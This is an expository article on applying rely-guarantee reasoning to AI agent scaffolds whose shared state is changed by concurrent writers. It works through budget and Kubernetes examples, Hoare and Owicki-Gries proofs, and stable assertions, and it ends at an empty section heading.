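# Rely-guarantee reasoning for AI agent scaffolds with concurrent writers to shared state

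## Agent scaffolds, shared state and model calls that take time

Rely-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a program behaves correctly while other programs change the data it works on. Cliff Jones introduced it in the early 1980s for programs that run in parallel on shared memory. The rely condition specifies which changes by others the program tolerates, and the guarantee condition specifies which changes the program itself may make. AI agents now share data in this way. Several may work at once on one code repository, database or cluster of servers, alongside people who edit the same files. Researchers wrote a good deal about the resulting conflicts in 2025 and 2026, mostly in database terms, but nobody seems to have published a rely-guarantee treatment of agents.

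### The program around the model

A language model turns text into text. To make an agent, engineers put an ordinary program, called a scaffold, around the model. The scaffold assembles the model's input, sends it to the model (the model call), reads the answer and carries out the action specified in it, such as opening a file or making a payment. It then adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The terms vary between sources. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses "harness" for the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around a model, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines the word in much the same way. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the loop. Here, "scaffold"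 means all of this code, because a proof has to cover all of it.

The part that matters most for a proof is the tool layer, the code through which every read or write requested by the model must pass. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, describe tool calls as the only channel by which an agent observes or changes files, database tables and other outside data. The model cannot touch a database. It can return text that the tool layer turns into a write, or refuses to. (An agent with an unrestricted command line has a tool layer too, but a proof gets little from it, since a single permitted command can write almost anywhere.)

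### Why proofs let the model answer anything

The scaffold's code can be read, but nobody understands the model comparably well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal verification for agents, finds that classical formal methods are hard to apply directly to language models because the models are random and rely on natural language. According to *BEAVER* (2025), researchers generally consider sound verification of such models infeasible because of their size. *BEAVER* makes progress with a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a prompt has some property, for models with openly available weights. However, a scaffold composes a new prompt at every turn, and a bound for one prompt gives little information about the response to the next.

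Proofs about scaffolds therefore tend not to depend on how the model behaves. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, leaves the model unverified and treats it as an adversary that may return anything the typed interface for tool calls allows. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents an agent harness with theorems checked in the proof assistant Lean, and its interpreter takes the model as a parameter and consults it as an oracle. In the worst-case version of this idea, the return value is arbitrary, so the proof must hold whatever the model answers. It still holds if a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or a switch to a newer model changes the answer. This approach can prove that an agent never overspends, but it cannot prove anything that depends on the model answering *well*, such as that the agent's purchases are sensible.

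This is a case of assume-guarantee reasoning. One proves that a component satisfies one property on the assumption that its environment satisfies another, and leaves the assumption to be proved separately. For instance, a proof about a sorting routine may assume that the comparison function is consistent. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption. A scaffold proof of this kind assumes very little about the model's answer, perhaps only that the tool layer has parsed it into a number. But it commonly assumes, often implicitly, that nothing else changes while the model call runs, which is a much stronger assumption.

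### Read, generate, write

How bad that second assumption is depends on how long the call takes and who else can write. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides an agent's operation into three phases. In the read phase, the agent captures the values of some shared data. In the generation phase, the model decides what to write and which tools to call. In the write phase, the operation commits its planned writes atomically, meaning no other writer can act partway through.

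The data captured in the read phase go into the model's input as a snapshot, which does not change when the original does. Lyu and colleagues describe a value once read as a fixed premise in the agent's context that every later inference uses, even after another writer has replaced the original. The agent learns of the change only through a fresh read or a message about it.

The generation phase is by far the longest. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, puts inference at seconds to minutes and tool execution at milliseconds. A thirty-second model call leaves time for three thousand tool actions of ten milliseconds each. Programmers can often ignore the gap between two adjacent lines of ordinary code for years without trouble, but when there is a model call between the lines, the gap takes up most of the running time.

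Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two coding agents on one file system. Agent A reads a module, `utils.py`, and begins to write `main.py`, which imports the function `f_A` from it. While A's model is still generating, agent B tidies up `utils.py` and renames the function `func_A`. A then saves `main.py`, which is based on the old version of `utils.py`. Each agent has done its own task correctly, but the program fails because `main.py` imports a name that no longer exists.

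That case is constructed, but Lyu and colleagues measured a similar one on a live cluster under Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty software image, and it listed the services at the start. A second agent had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later take a small share of real traffic. It read that service's image 4.5 seconds into the run and created the canary from it at 6.1 seconds. The first agent made its repairs at 8.2 seconds, using its original list, which did not include the canary. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the good image. The agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule assigning each agent its own objects to write would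 not have helped.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. Yang and colleagues attribute "inter-agent misalignment", 36.9% of the failures in one published taxonomy, to stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan thinks existing taxonomies record mostly failures of cognition and coordination, and that concurrency failures are largely missing from them because current benchmarks do not put shared data under contention. In his pilot with a real model, writes based on outdated reads occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, but he had engineered the two extremes and does not offer the figures as a measure of prevalence. Lyu and colleagues found that uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials on ten workloads chosen for contention. These figures show that the failure is easy to provoke, and a proof has to cover it even if it is rare in practice.

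### The budget example and its sequential proof

A smaller example makes the logic easier to see. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, list among the specifications already common in work on agent reliability that spending on tool calls stay within the remaining budget. Suppose that several agents draw on one balance *b*, which starts at 100 and must never fall below zero. The scaffold of one agent runs this program:

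```
r := b                 read the balance
a := model(r)          ask the model how much to spend
if a ≤ r then          check the answer against the copy
    b := b − a         subtract, in one atomic step
```

The variables *r* and *a* are private to the scaffold, and the copy *r* is called the snapshot. The balance *b* is shared state, which means data that more than one writer can change. A writer may be an agent, a tool, a background process or a person.

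The standard notation for a claim about such a program is the Hoare triple, which Tony Hoare published in 1969. It is written {P} S {Q}, where P is a precondition, S a program and Q a postcondition. As *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics* (2026) formulates it, the triple means that any execution of S that starts in a state satisfying P will, if it terminates, end in a state satisfying Q. Because the triple covers every such execution, it suits model calls, which can lead from the same starting state to many different states. It does not cover calls that never return.

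Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, collect the rules needed to prove the budget program correct. Four of them do most of the work:

- ASSIGNMENT: {P[x := t]} x := t {P}. For P to hold after the assignment, P with *t* substituted for *x* must hold before it.
- RANDOM ASSIGNMENT: {P} x := ? {P}, provided that *x* does not occur free in P. The statement x := ? gives *x* an arbitrary value, so whatever P says about other variables stays true.
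- CONSEQUENCE: one may strengthen a precondition and weaken a postcondition.
- COMPOSITION: from {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q} follows {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.

The usual rule for conditionals is to prove each branch separately, adding the outcome of the test to its precondition. The survey does not discuss language models, so treating the model call as a := ? applies its axiom to a new case. This assignment expresses exactly that the call can return any value. The proof takes six lines, in which "skip" is the statement that does nothing.

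| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {b ≥ 0} r := b {r = b ∧ b ≥ 0} | ASSIGNMENT and CONSEQUENCE: putting *b* for *r* in the postcondition gives b = b ∧ b ≥ 0, which follows from b ≥ 0 |
| 2 | {r = b ∧ b ≥ 0} a := ? {r = b ∧ b ≥ 0} | RANDOM ASSIGNMENT: *a* does not occur in the assertion |
| 3 | {r = b ∧ b ≥ 0 ∧ a ≤ r} b := b − a {b ≥ 0} | ASSIGNMENT demands b − a ≥ 0 beforehand; r = b and a ≤ r give a ≤ b, hence b − a ≥ 0 |
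| 4 | {r = b ∧ b ≥ 0 ∧ a > r} skip {b ≥ 0} | nothing changes, and b ≥ 0 is part of the precondition |
| 5 | {r = b ∧ b ≥ 0} if a ≤ r then b := b − a {b ≥ 0} | rule for conditionals, from lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | {b ≥ 0} the whole program {b ≥ 0} | COMPOSITION of lines 1, 2 and 5 |

Every intermediate assertion contains b ≥ 0, so the balance is also never negative between steps. The proof assumes nothing about the model. If the model answers 70, the balance drops to 30, and if it answers 7,000, the check fails and the balance does not change. A negative answer would raise the balance, so a real scaffold should refuse it, but b ≥ 0 would still hold.

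### The run that breaks it

Now let a second agent spend 50 from the same balance while the first agent's model call is running.

| Event | b | r | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold reads the balance | 100 | 100 | – |
| The model call begins | 100 | 100 | – |
| The second agent spends 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| The model returns 70 | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| The scaffold checks 70 ≤ 100 and proceeds | 50 | 100 | 70 |
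| The scaffold subtracts 70 | −20 | 100 | 70 |

The proof goes wrong at line 2. *r* = *b* is true before the call, but afterwards *r* is 100 and *b* is 50. The other half of the assertion, *b* ≥ 0, still holds at that point but is too weak to justify the subtraction. Line 3 is sound, since the subtraction would be safe if *r* still equaled *b*, but its precondition is false when the scaffold reaches it.

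Another of Apt and Olderog's rules, INVARIANCE, shows why the error is easy to miss. It allows an assertion P to be carried unchanged across a statement S if no variable in P belongs to change(S), the set of variables that S may change. For the model call, that set contains only *a*, while the assertion mentions *r* and *b*, so the side condition holds and anyone checking the proof would accept the step. The rule is sound for a program that runs alone, but change(S) comes from the text of S, and the assignment that lowered the balance is in another agent's program. The same objection applies to the short gaps before the call and between the check and the subtraction, when a second writer could also change the balance.

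A stricter treatment of the model would not have caught this, because the proof already covered every value of *a*, including 70, and 70 was a reasonable answer to a prompt that showed a balance of 100. The second agent may also have behaved correctly, running the same scaffold with the same valid proof and checking its 50 against its own copy of 100. Programs that are correct alone can give wrong results when run in parallel, as Apt and Olderog show with three assignments. Starting from x = 0, the program x := x + 1; x := x + 1 ends with x = 2, and so does x := 2. When the two run in parallel, x can end at 3 if x := 2 runs between the two increments.

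The atomic subtraction does prevent a different fault, which Yang and colleagues call a lost update. If the last line were b := r − a, the scaffold would write 100 − 70 = 30 over the second agent's 50. The balance would satisfy b ≥ 0 even though the agents had spent 120 out of 100. An invariant on the stored balance prevents overspending only if every writer keeps that balance accurate.

Fixing line 2 first requires stating, in a form a proof can use, what other writers may do to *b* during the call. For example, a promise that they only add money would be enough for the budget program, though r = b would still fail. The next step is to work out which facts stay true under the permitted changes, and what rule should replace RANDOM ASSIGNMENT when the call takes a minute and other writers are active. Someone must also show that the other agents, the database and the people with access stay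 within the stated limits, which may be hard when one of those people has a spreadsheet open. If they give no usable promise, the scaffold may have to check the balance again at the moment it writes, and decide what to do with the model's minute of work if the check fails. Some limits will be so loose that a proof can account for them all and still establish nothing about the money.

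## Rely and guarantee conditions and how they combine proofs

Hoare triples proved separately for two agents' scaffolds are not enough to verify the scaffolds running in parallel, because a triple describes only a program's first and last states, and other writers can act on the states in between. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) explains why no rule can combine the proofs from the triples alone. The programs x := 1; x := x + 1 and x := 2 satisfy exactly the same triples, because each, run alone, ends with x = 2. Two copies of x := 2 in parallel also end with x = 2, so a useful rule should prove x ≤ 2 for them. A rule that used only triples would then also prove x ≤ 2 for x := 1; x := x + 1 in parallel with x := 2, but that pair, like Apt and Olderog's in the first section, can end with x = 3.

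A proof for parallel programs needs some information about their intermediate steps. In the 1970s, Susan Owicki and David Gries took this information from the finished proofs of all the programs involved. A few years later, Cliff Jones put it into each program's specification, before anyone had written the code.

### Checking every assertion against every step

Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, start by proving each process correct as though it ran alone, with an assertion written before every statement. Then they check whether the other processes can spoil the proof. Let P be an assertion in one process's proof, and let T be an assignment in another process, with precondition pre(T). T does not interfere with P if

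```
{P ∧ pre(T)}  T  {P}
```

holds, which means that running T never turns P from true to false. If every such check succeeds, including the checks on the final assertions, the proofs are *interference-free*. The processes may then run in parallel, and when all have finished, all their postconditions hold together.

A correct program can fail a check because an assertion is too strong. In one of Owicki and Gries's examples, x starts at 0, one process adds 1 and another adds 2, each in an atomic step. The natural precondition for the first process is x = 0, which the other process can make false. Owicki and Gries weaken it to x = 0 ∨ x = 2, and weaken the other precondition to x = 0 ∨ x = 1. All four checks then succeed. The first process ends with x = 1 ∨ x = 3 and the second with x = 2 ∨ x = 3. Both conditions hold when the two processes have finished, so x = 3.

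Two copies of the budget scaffold do not come off so well. Number their private variables, so that the first copy has r₁ and a₁ and the second has r₂ and a₂. The sequential proof of the first copy has r₁ = b throughout the model call, and the second copy contains the subtraction b := b − a₂. The check is

```
{r₁ = b ∧ r₂ = b ∧ b ≥ 0 ∧ a₂ ≤ r₂}  b := b − a₂  {r₁ = b}
```

and it fails whenever a₂ is not zero. A method from 1976 thus finds the overspending bug, provided that somebody has both scaffolds and both proofs on the desk.

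Owicki and Gries call the checking "quite mechanical" and think a careful programmer is unlikely to miss a case. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), objects that because the checking comes last, it can expose a mistaken assumption after people have built a good deal of work on it. Amadio objects that anyone combining two proofs should need to know only what each one proves, not how. Both objections apply strongly to agents. A supplier may change another agent's scaffold every week, and someone would then have to recheck every proof that had been checked against it. A person with access to the database has no program text, so there is no list of assignments to check.

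### The rely-guarantee judgement

Jones's remedy first appeared in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (1981). Each specification gains a rely condition R on the steps of other writers and a guarantee condition G on the program's own steps. Both are relations, meaning sets of pairs of states, with each pair giving the state before a step and the state after it. If *b* is the balance before a step and *b′* is the balance after it, "nobody lowers the balance" becomes b ≤ b′.

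Wickerson, Dodds and Parkinson (2010), in *Explicit stabilisation for modular rely-guarantee reasoning*, write the resulting claim about a program C as

```
R, G ⊢ {p} C {q}
```

To read it, take any execution of C that starts in a state satisfying p. Before, between and after the steps of C, let other writers take any number of environment steps, all of them in R. The judgement then makes two claims:

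- every step that C takes is in G;
- if C terminates, the state satisfies q.

The second claim still applies if other writers act after C has finished. A postcondition that was true only for an instant, until the next permitted write, would not qualify. (Strictly, ⊢ means that the proof rules derive the claim and ⊨ means that the claim is true. The rules are sound, so whatever they derive is true.)

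Ordinary Hoare logic is a special case. {p} C {q} is valid exactly when the judgement is valid with R as the identity relation, under which the environment changes nothing, and with a G that permits every step. Amadio sets this as an exercise. The sequential proof of the budget program therefore had an implicit rely condition, the strictest one possible.

Like a Hoare triple, the judgement covers only partial correctness. It does not promise that C finishes, so a scaffold whose model call hangs forever satisfies every postcondition. The scaffold must still keep its guarantee, because the first claim covers every step of every run, finished or not. Amadio compares an endless loop that does nothing with a program that sets x to 0 and then enters the same loop. Neither finishes, but with the identity relation as G, only the first satisfies its specification. The guarantee therefore limits what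 an agent can do to the database while it runs, which is useful when a run may last for hours. Deadlock, in which programs wait for one another forever, needs separate treatment, and Jones said in 1983 that his method did not yet handle it.

### When another writer breaks the rely condition

Suppose R allows no step that lowers the balance, and an accountant lowers it by hand during a model call. The definition covers only runs in which every environment step is in R, so it does not cover the whole run. It does cover the part before the accountant's edit, because that part is itself a run that meets this condition, but the judgement implies nothing about what happens after the edit.

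*Deriving Laws for Developing Concurrent Programs in a Rely-Guarantee Style* (Hayes, Meinicke and Meiring, 2021) makes this explicit by treating the rely condition as a command. If the environment takes a step outside R, the command aborts, and any behaviour is acceptable after an abort. From that point, the program no longer has to keep its guarantee or reach its postcondition.

When several agents share data, losing the guarantee is the more serious loss, because other proofs may depend on this scaffold never making the balance negative. Once the accountant has intervened, the scaffold may make it negative, as in the run that took the balance from 50 to −20. One forbidden write can therefore undermine proofs about programs whose own data it never touched. Those programs may still behave correctly, but their proofs no longer establish that they will.

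### The rules

Wickerson and colleagues give a complete set of rules, most of which resemble their sequential counterparts. COMPOSITION, for example, carries over with the same R and G in every premise. The new ideas are in three of the rules.

The rule for a *basic command* c, meaning a command that runs in one atomic step, has four premises:

- {p} c {q} holds as an ordinary Hoare triple;
- every step that c can take from a state satisfying p is in G;
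- p is stable under R;
- q is stable under R.

These premises imply R, G ⊢ {p} c {q}. An assertion is stable under R if no step in R can make it false once it is true. The premise about G covers only states that satisfy p. The budget update b := b − a can make the balance negative from an arbitrary state, but not from one in which 0 ≤ a ≤ b, so a suitable precondition lets the scaffold guarantee a non-negative balance.

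Evaluating an expression may take more than one step, and a proof has to account for this. Hayes and colleagues point out that x + x can be odd for an integer x if another process changes x between the two reads. Their laws allow for such changes during evaluation. Owicki and Gries instead require each expression to refer at most once to at most one variable that other processes can change. A scaffold that copies three files into a prompt breaks that restriction, so a proof should treat the copying as three commands and allow for other writers acting between them.

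The *weakening* rule extends CONSEQUENCE to the rely and guarantee relations. A proof for R′ and G′ also holds for any R contained in R′ and any G that contains G′. The rule also allows a stronger precondition and a weaker postcondition. A program that works when others take any step in R′ still works when they take only steps in R, and if all its own steps are in G′, they are also in G.

The *parallel* rule combines two programs:

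```
R ∪ G₂, G₁ ⊢ {p₁} C₁ {q₁}        R ∪ G₁, G₂ ⊢ {p₂} C₂ {q₂}
-----------------------------------------------------------
      R, G₁ ∪ G₂ ⊢ {p₁ ∧ p₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {q₁ ∧ q₂}
```

R describes the writers outside the pair. C₁'s environment is those writers plus C₂, so its rely condition is R ∪ G₂. Likewise, C₂'s rely condition is R ∪ G₁. The pair can take any step that either program can take, so the guarantee in the conclusion is G₁ ∪ G₂. The pair's specification has the same form as a single program's, so one can add a third program without revisiting the first two proofs.

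With ten different writers, one checks each program against its own specification, then checks that each writer's guarantee is contained in the rely condition of each of the other nine, which takes 90 comparisons of relations. An eleventh writer adds 20 more, but nobody has to reread the code of the first ten unless a comparison fails.

### Why the mutual dependence is not circular

The proof about C₁ assumes that C₂ keeps its guarantee, and the proof about C₂ assumes the same of C₁. The parallel rule therefore seems circular, because neither guarantee has independent support.

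Amadio proves by contradiction that neither program breaks its guarantee in a joint run where outside writers keep to R. If one did, there would be a first step outside a guarantee. Say C₁ takes it, and count the steps of C₂ as environment steps for C₁. All earlier steps by outside writers were in R, and all earlier steps by C₂ were in G₂, because no program had yet broken its guarantee. C₁ has therefore met only steps in R ∪ G₂, which its own judgement allows for. Under that judgement, the next step of C₁ must be in G₁, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies if C₂ takes the step, so there is no first violation and therefore no violation.

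When both programs have finished, the environment of each has taken only steps that its enlarged rely condition permits, so both postconditions, q₁ and q₂, hold. If C₁ finishes first, q₁ still holds after the remaining steps of C₂, because the judgement also covers environment steps after termination.

This reasoning works only if guarantees constrain single steps. It would fail for guarantees about what eventually happens. Suppose two agents each wait for the other to write a report before writing their own. "If the other eventually writes, so will this one" is true of both, but neither ever writes. The argument relies on identifying the first step that violates a guarantee, and here there is no such step.

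G must also contain the identity relation, because a program takes some steps that change no variable, such as moving past a finished statement. Amadio shows that if G could exclude these steps, the rules would derive guarantees that the program violates. The condition adds no difficulty for a scaffold, since a step that leaves the data unchanged does not disturb other writers.

### Two budget scaffolds

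None of the sources treats a budget scaffold, so the proofs here apply the sources' rules to a new case. We assume that the tool layer refuses negative amounts, so a ≥ 0. We treat the model call as the single step a := ?, which occurs when the answer arrives. Other writers may act before and after this step.

The sequential proof used r = b, which any increase or decrease in the balance would falsify. The subtraction is safe as long as the balance is *at least* the snapshot, so r ≤ b is enough. That assertion is stable under the rely condition "others never lower b and never touch r or a", and a proof under this condition succeeds.

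| Command | Assertion before | Assertion after | Effect on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| r := b | b ≥ 0 | r ≤ b ∧ b ≥ 0 | none |
| a := ? | r ≤ b ∧ b ≥ 0 | a ≥ 0 ∧ r ≤ b ∧ b ≥ 0 | none |
| b := b − a, if a ≤ r | 0 ≤ a ≤ r ≤ b | b ≥ 0 | falls by a, to no less than 0 |
| skip, if a > r | b ≥ 0 | b ≥ 0 | none |

The guarantee, taken from the last column, is that each step of the scaffold either leaves the balance unchanged or lowers it to a non-negative value. As a relation, this is b′ = b ∨ 0 ≤ b′ ≤ b.

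If two copies run with no other writers, the parallel rule requires the first copy's proof to hold under a rely condition that includes the second copy's guarantee. That guarantee permits a step from b = 100 to b = 50. If r₁ is 100, the step makes r₁ ≤ b false, so the assertion is not stable and the first row of the table fails. By symmetry, the second copy's proof also fails. Each proof requires that the other copy never lower the balance, but both copies are meant to lower it.

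Better assertions would not help. The assertion just before the subtraction must imply a₁ ≤ b, and it must stay true if the second copy lowers b to 0. Since a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ must then be 0, which means the scaffold never spends anything. More directly, a sound proof system cannot prove that the pair keeps b ≥ 0, because the two correct-looking scaffolds in the first section took the balance to −20.

Owicki and Gries's check finds this bug too, but it needs two finished proofs to do so. Here it is enough to compare two short relations, b ≤ b′ on the rely side and b′ = b ∨ 0 ≤ b′ ≤ b on the guarantee side. A team could notice the mismatch before writing either scaffold. (Some failures of the parallel rule are false alarms. Amadio gives the example of two processes that each add 1 to x, where a relation can express "x rises by one" but not "this happens only once", and where the usual repair is to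 add auxiliary variables, which record history for the sake of the proof.)

### A second writer that only adds money

Suppose a script that credits refunds to the account replaces the second scaffold. It runs b := b + d in one atomic step, where d is private to the script and d ≥ 0. Its guarantee is that b ≤ b′ and the remaining scaffold's variables don't change. Suppose also that any outside writers can only add money to the account and don't change either program's private variables.

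The scaffold's enlarged rely condition now permits only steps that keep or raise the balance, and the table is a valid proof under that condition. The script's proof needs only the assertion d ≥ 0, which no other writer can affect. The parallel rule therefore applies, so if b ≥ 0 and d ≥ 0 at the start, then b ≥ 0 when both have finished. Only the scaffold's proof depends on what the other writer does to the balance.

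In a typical run, the scaffold reads a balance of 100, the script adds 50 during the model call, the model returns 70 as the payment, and the balance goes from 150 to 80. The snapshot was out of date, but the payment was safe because the actual balance was higher than the snapshot. However, if the model had returned 120, the scaffold would have refused the payment because it exceeded the snapshot, even though the account held 150.

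The script has to add the money atomically. Suppose instead that it reads a balance of 100, someone else credits 50, and the script then writes back 100 + 20 = 120. The balance falls from 150 to 120, so the script has broken its guarantee to only add money.

In the conclusion of the parallel rule, the pair's guarantee is the union of the two programs' guarantees. It includes lowering the balance, because the scaffold still spends. A second refund script can join the pair, but a second spending scaffold cannot, as we can tell from the pair's guarantee without looking at either program.

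### Many copies of one program

Operators often run many copies of the same scaffold, which simplifies the parallel rule. Suppose one copy satisfies its judgement with relations R and G. If G ⊆ R, then R ∪ G = R, so both premises of the parallel rule hold and the pair has the same R and G as the single copy. Repeating the argument covers any number of copies, so checking G ⊆ R replaces all the pairwise comparisons.

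Hayes and Meinicke (2026), in *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency*, derive a general version of this condition algebraically. They treat rely and guarantee conditions as commands and ask when such a command distributes over parallel composition, much as multiplication distributes over addition. A guarantee always distributes, because a pair keeps G exactly when each member keeps it. A rely condition alone does not, because a rely condition on the pair covers only outside writers, while a rely condition on each member also covers the other member. A rely and a guarantee together distribute when G ⊆ R. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

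Their example is a parallel version of the sieve of Eratosthenes. Many threads share a set that begins with all the integers from 2 to N, and each thread removes the larger multiples of its own number. Every thread relies on the others only to remove elements, and it guarantees to remove only those multiples, so each guarantee implies every rely condition. The postconditions show that no composite number remains, and the guarantees, which constrain what the threads do as they run, show that no thread has removed a prime.

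Two refund scripts pass the same test because both rely on b ≤ b′ and both guarantee it, but two budget scaffolds fail. The algebra lets one reject the budget design with a single comparison, though it does not make the spending program any safer. A scaffold also calls its model repeatedly, so a full proof needs rules for loops, which *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (2025) covers. An assertion in a loop must remain true despite other writers' changes on every pass, including those made during each model call.

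## Stable assertions and how to stabilize an unstable one

The budget scaffold's proof works because r ≤ b can replace r = b. That replacement is easy to find with only two variables, but guessing is a poor method when a scaffold copies a dozen files and database rows into a prompt. Wickerson and colleagues provide two operators that calculate stable assertions from an unstable one: the strongest that it implies, and the weakest that implies it. Sometimes the result is "true" or "false", which means that no better choice of assertion would have helped.

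### What stability requires

Formally, p is stable under R if, for all states s and s′,

```
p holds in s  and  (s, s′) ∈ R   together imply   p holds in s′
```

If others never lower the balance, b ≥ 70 is stable. b = 100 is not, since a refund can turn 100 into 120.

Hayes and colleagues prove that an assertion that is stable under R is also stable under R*, the relation that connects two states whenever zero or more steps of R lead from one to the other. If one step cannot make the assertion false, the next step also starts from a state where it is true, and so on. Checking a single step is therefore enough even when thousands occur during a model call, and an hour-long call needs no more checking than one that takes a second.

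Hayes and colleagues give an example with a shared set *w*, which other processes can only shrink, and a private copy *pw*. The copy may contain elements that are no longer in *w*, but pw ⊇ w remains true. Similarly, if other agents can only close support tickets, an agent working from a snapshot of the open ones may try to handle a closed ticket, but it will not miss an open one. The repair agent in the Kubernetes example could miss services, because the other agent could also create them.

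*Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Nemati and Dam, 2025) distinguishes a thread's record of what it has read from the current state of the shared data. Other threads cannot change a thread's local variables, so the record stays the same while the thread waits. Inferring that the shared data still match the record also requires stability. If a fact about the shared data held just after the thread's last step, and the fact is stable, then it holds now.

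In the budget example, "the balance was 100 when the scaffold read it" stays true during the model call, but b = 100 may not. If the scaffold puts "The balance is 100" into a prompt, that statement may become false before the model produces its first word.

### Combining stable assertions

If p and q are stable, so are p ∧ q and p ∨ q. A permitted step from a state where both hold leaves both true. If only one holds, the step leaves that one true, and therefore the disjunction as well. One can therefore check a long assertion piece by piece. Many pieces are easy to check, because any assertion that mentions only variables other writers never change is stable.

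Negation does not preserve stability. If others can only lower the balance, b ≤ 70 is stable but b > 70 is not.

Logical consequence does not preserve it either, which is easier to overlook. Suppose that others may lower the balance but never below 0. Then b = 0 is stable, because there is nothing left to take. It implies b = 0 ∨ b = 70, but this weaker assertion is unstable, since a step from 70 to 60 makes it false. (Nemati and Dam give a similar counterexample, with x = 0, x = 0 ∨ x = 1 and an environment that changes x from 1 to 2.)

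If the balance is 0, the weaker assertion also stays true. But once a proof uses CONSEQUENCE to replace b = 0 with the disjunction, it can no longer rule out 70. It is safer to keep the stable assertion while other writers can act and weaken it only at the end.

A conjunction can also be stable when one of its parts is not. Wickerson and colleagues use this in a proof about the memory manager of Version 7 Unix, which allocates blocks of memory to client programs. The assertion that a block is allocated to a particular client is unstable by itself, because a call from another client might free the block. In the proof, each client receives a token with its block and must give up the token to free the block. No other client can hold that token, so the assertion that the client has both the block and its token is stable. The same argument could apply to an agent with an exclusive claim on a support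 ticket, provided that the tool layer enforces the claim.

### The floor and the ceiling

Wickerson and colleagues call their operators the floor, ⌊p⌋, and the ceiling, ⌈p⌉, after the functions that round a number down and up. Both depend on R:

```
⌊p⌋ holds in s   if p holds in every s′ with (s, s′) ∈ R*
⌈p⌉ holds in s   if p holds in some s′ with (s′, s) ∈ R*
```

The floor ⌊p⌋ holds in a state if p is true there and stays true whatever permitted steps follow. The ceiling ⌈p⌉ holds in a state if permitted steps could have led to that state from one where p was true. R* includes the case of zero steps, so ⌊p⌋ implies p, and p implies ⌈p⌉.

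Both results are stable. Suppose a permitted step leads from s to t. If s satisfies the floor, every state reachable from t is also reachable from s, so p holds in all of them and t satisfies the floor. If s satisfies the ceiling, some path leads to s from a state satisfying p. The new step extends that path to t, so t satisfies the ceiling.

The floor ⌊p⌋ is the weakest stable assertion that implies p. If a stable assertion q implies p, then wherever q holds, both q and p stay true along every permitted path, so q implies ⌊p⌋. By a similar argument, the ceiling is the strongest stable assertion that p implies.

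It follows that if q is stable, then ⌈p⌉ implies q exactly when p implies q. Wickerson (2013) states this as a general property in *Concurrent verification for sequential programs*. Someone who already has a stable candidate q can therefore check whether p implies q without working out ⌈p⌉. The step from r = b to r ≤ b in the budget proof is an example.

Wickerson and colleagues illustrate the operators with a variable x that others may only increase. ⌈x = 0⌉ is x ≥ 0, and ⌊x = 0⌋ is false because x can leave 0 at any moment. ⌊x ≠ 0⌋ is x > 0, which excludes negative values because they could later rise to 0. ⌈x ≠ 0⌉ is true, so knowing x ≠ 0 at one moment gives no lasting information about x.

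### The budget under two rely conditions

The same formulas apply to the balance *b*. Under the rely condition *Down* (b′ = b ∨ 0 ≤ b′ ≤ b), others may lower *b* but never below 0, and under *Up* (b ≤ b′), they may only raise it. Under either condition, others may not change the scaffold's private variables *r* and *a*.

| p | ⌈p⌉ under Down | ⌊p⌋ under Down | ⌈p⌉ under Up | ⌊p⌋ under Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
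| b = 100 | 0 ≤ b ≤ 100 | false | b ≥ 100 | false |
| b ≥ 70 | b ≥ 0 | false | b ≥ 70 | b ≥ 70 |
| r = b ∧ b ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ b ≤ r | r = b = 0 | 0 ≤ r ≤ b | false |

If b starts at 100, one step permitted by Down can take it to any value from 0 to 100, and further steps can't take it outside that range, so the ceiling of b = 100 is 0 ≤ b ≤ 100. Under Up, b can reach any value from 100 upward, so the ceiling is b ≥ 100.

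Suppose an agent needs at least 70 in the account when its model call returns. Under Up, b ≥ 70 is stable, so it is enough to have 70 at the start. Under Down, the floor is false, so no opening balance is sufficient. The rely condition allows even an account holding a million to be emptied before the call returns.

The last row concerns the snapshot. Under Up, the ceiling contains r ≤ b, which the earlier proof used. Under Down, it contains b ≤ r instead, so a ≤ r does not imply a ≤ b. The second budget scaffold's guarantee is exactly Down, which is why two copies could not run together.

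A lower limit on the balance would give a stronger stable assertion. If others may never take the balance below 70, then ⌈b = 100⌉ is 70 ≤ b ≤ 100, and b ≥ 70 is stable. A limit on the total that others withdraw during one call would also help, but *b* alone does not record that total, so the proof would need an auxiliary variable for it. A limit on the size of each withdrawal would not help, because R* allows any number of steps. If others may take at most 10 per step and never take the balance below 0, ten steps can still empty an account holding 100, so ⌈b = 100⌉ is 0 ≤ b ≤ 100, as it is without the withdrawal limit.

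In general, a larger rely condition gives a weaker postcondition. If R is contained in R′, then ⌈p⌉ under R implies ⌈p⌉ under R′. For the floor, the implication runs the other way, so tolerating more changes also means requiring more at the start. When no other writer exists, b = 100 stays b = 100. When some writers only add money and others only spend it, the rely condition is Down ∪ Up, and all that remains of b = 100 is b ≥ 0. (With no restriction on the other writers, even that would go.)

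### From a sequential proof to a stable one

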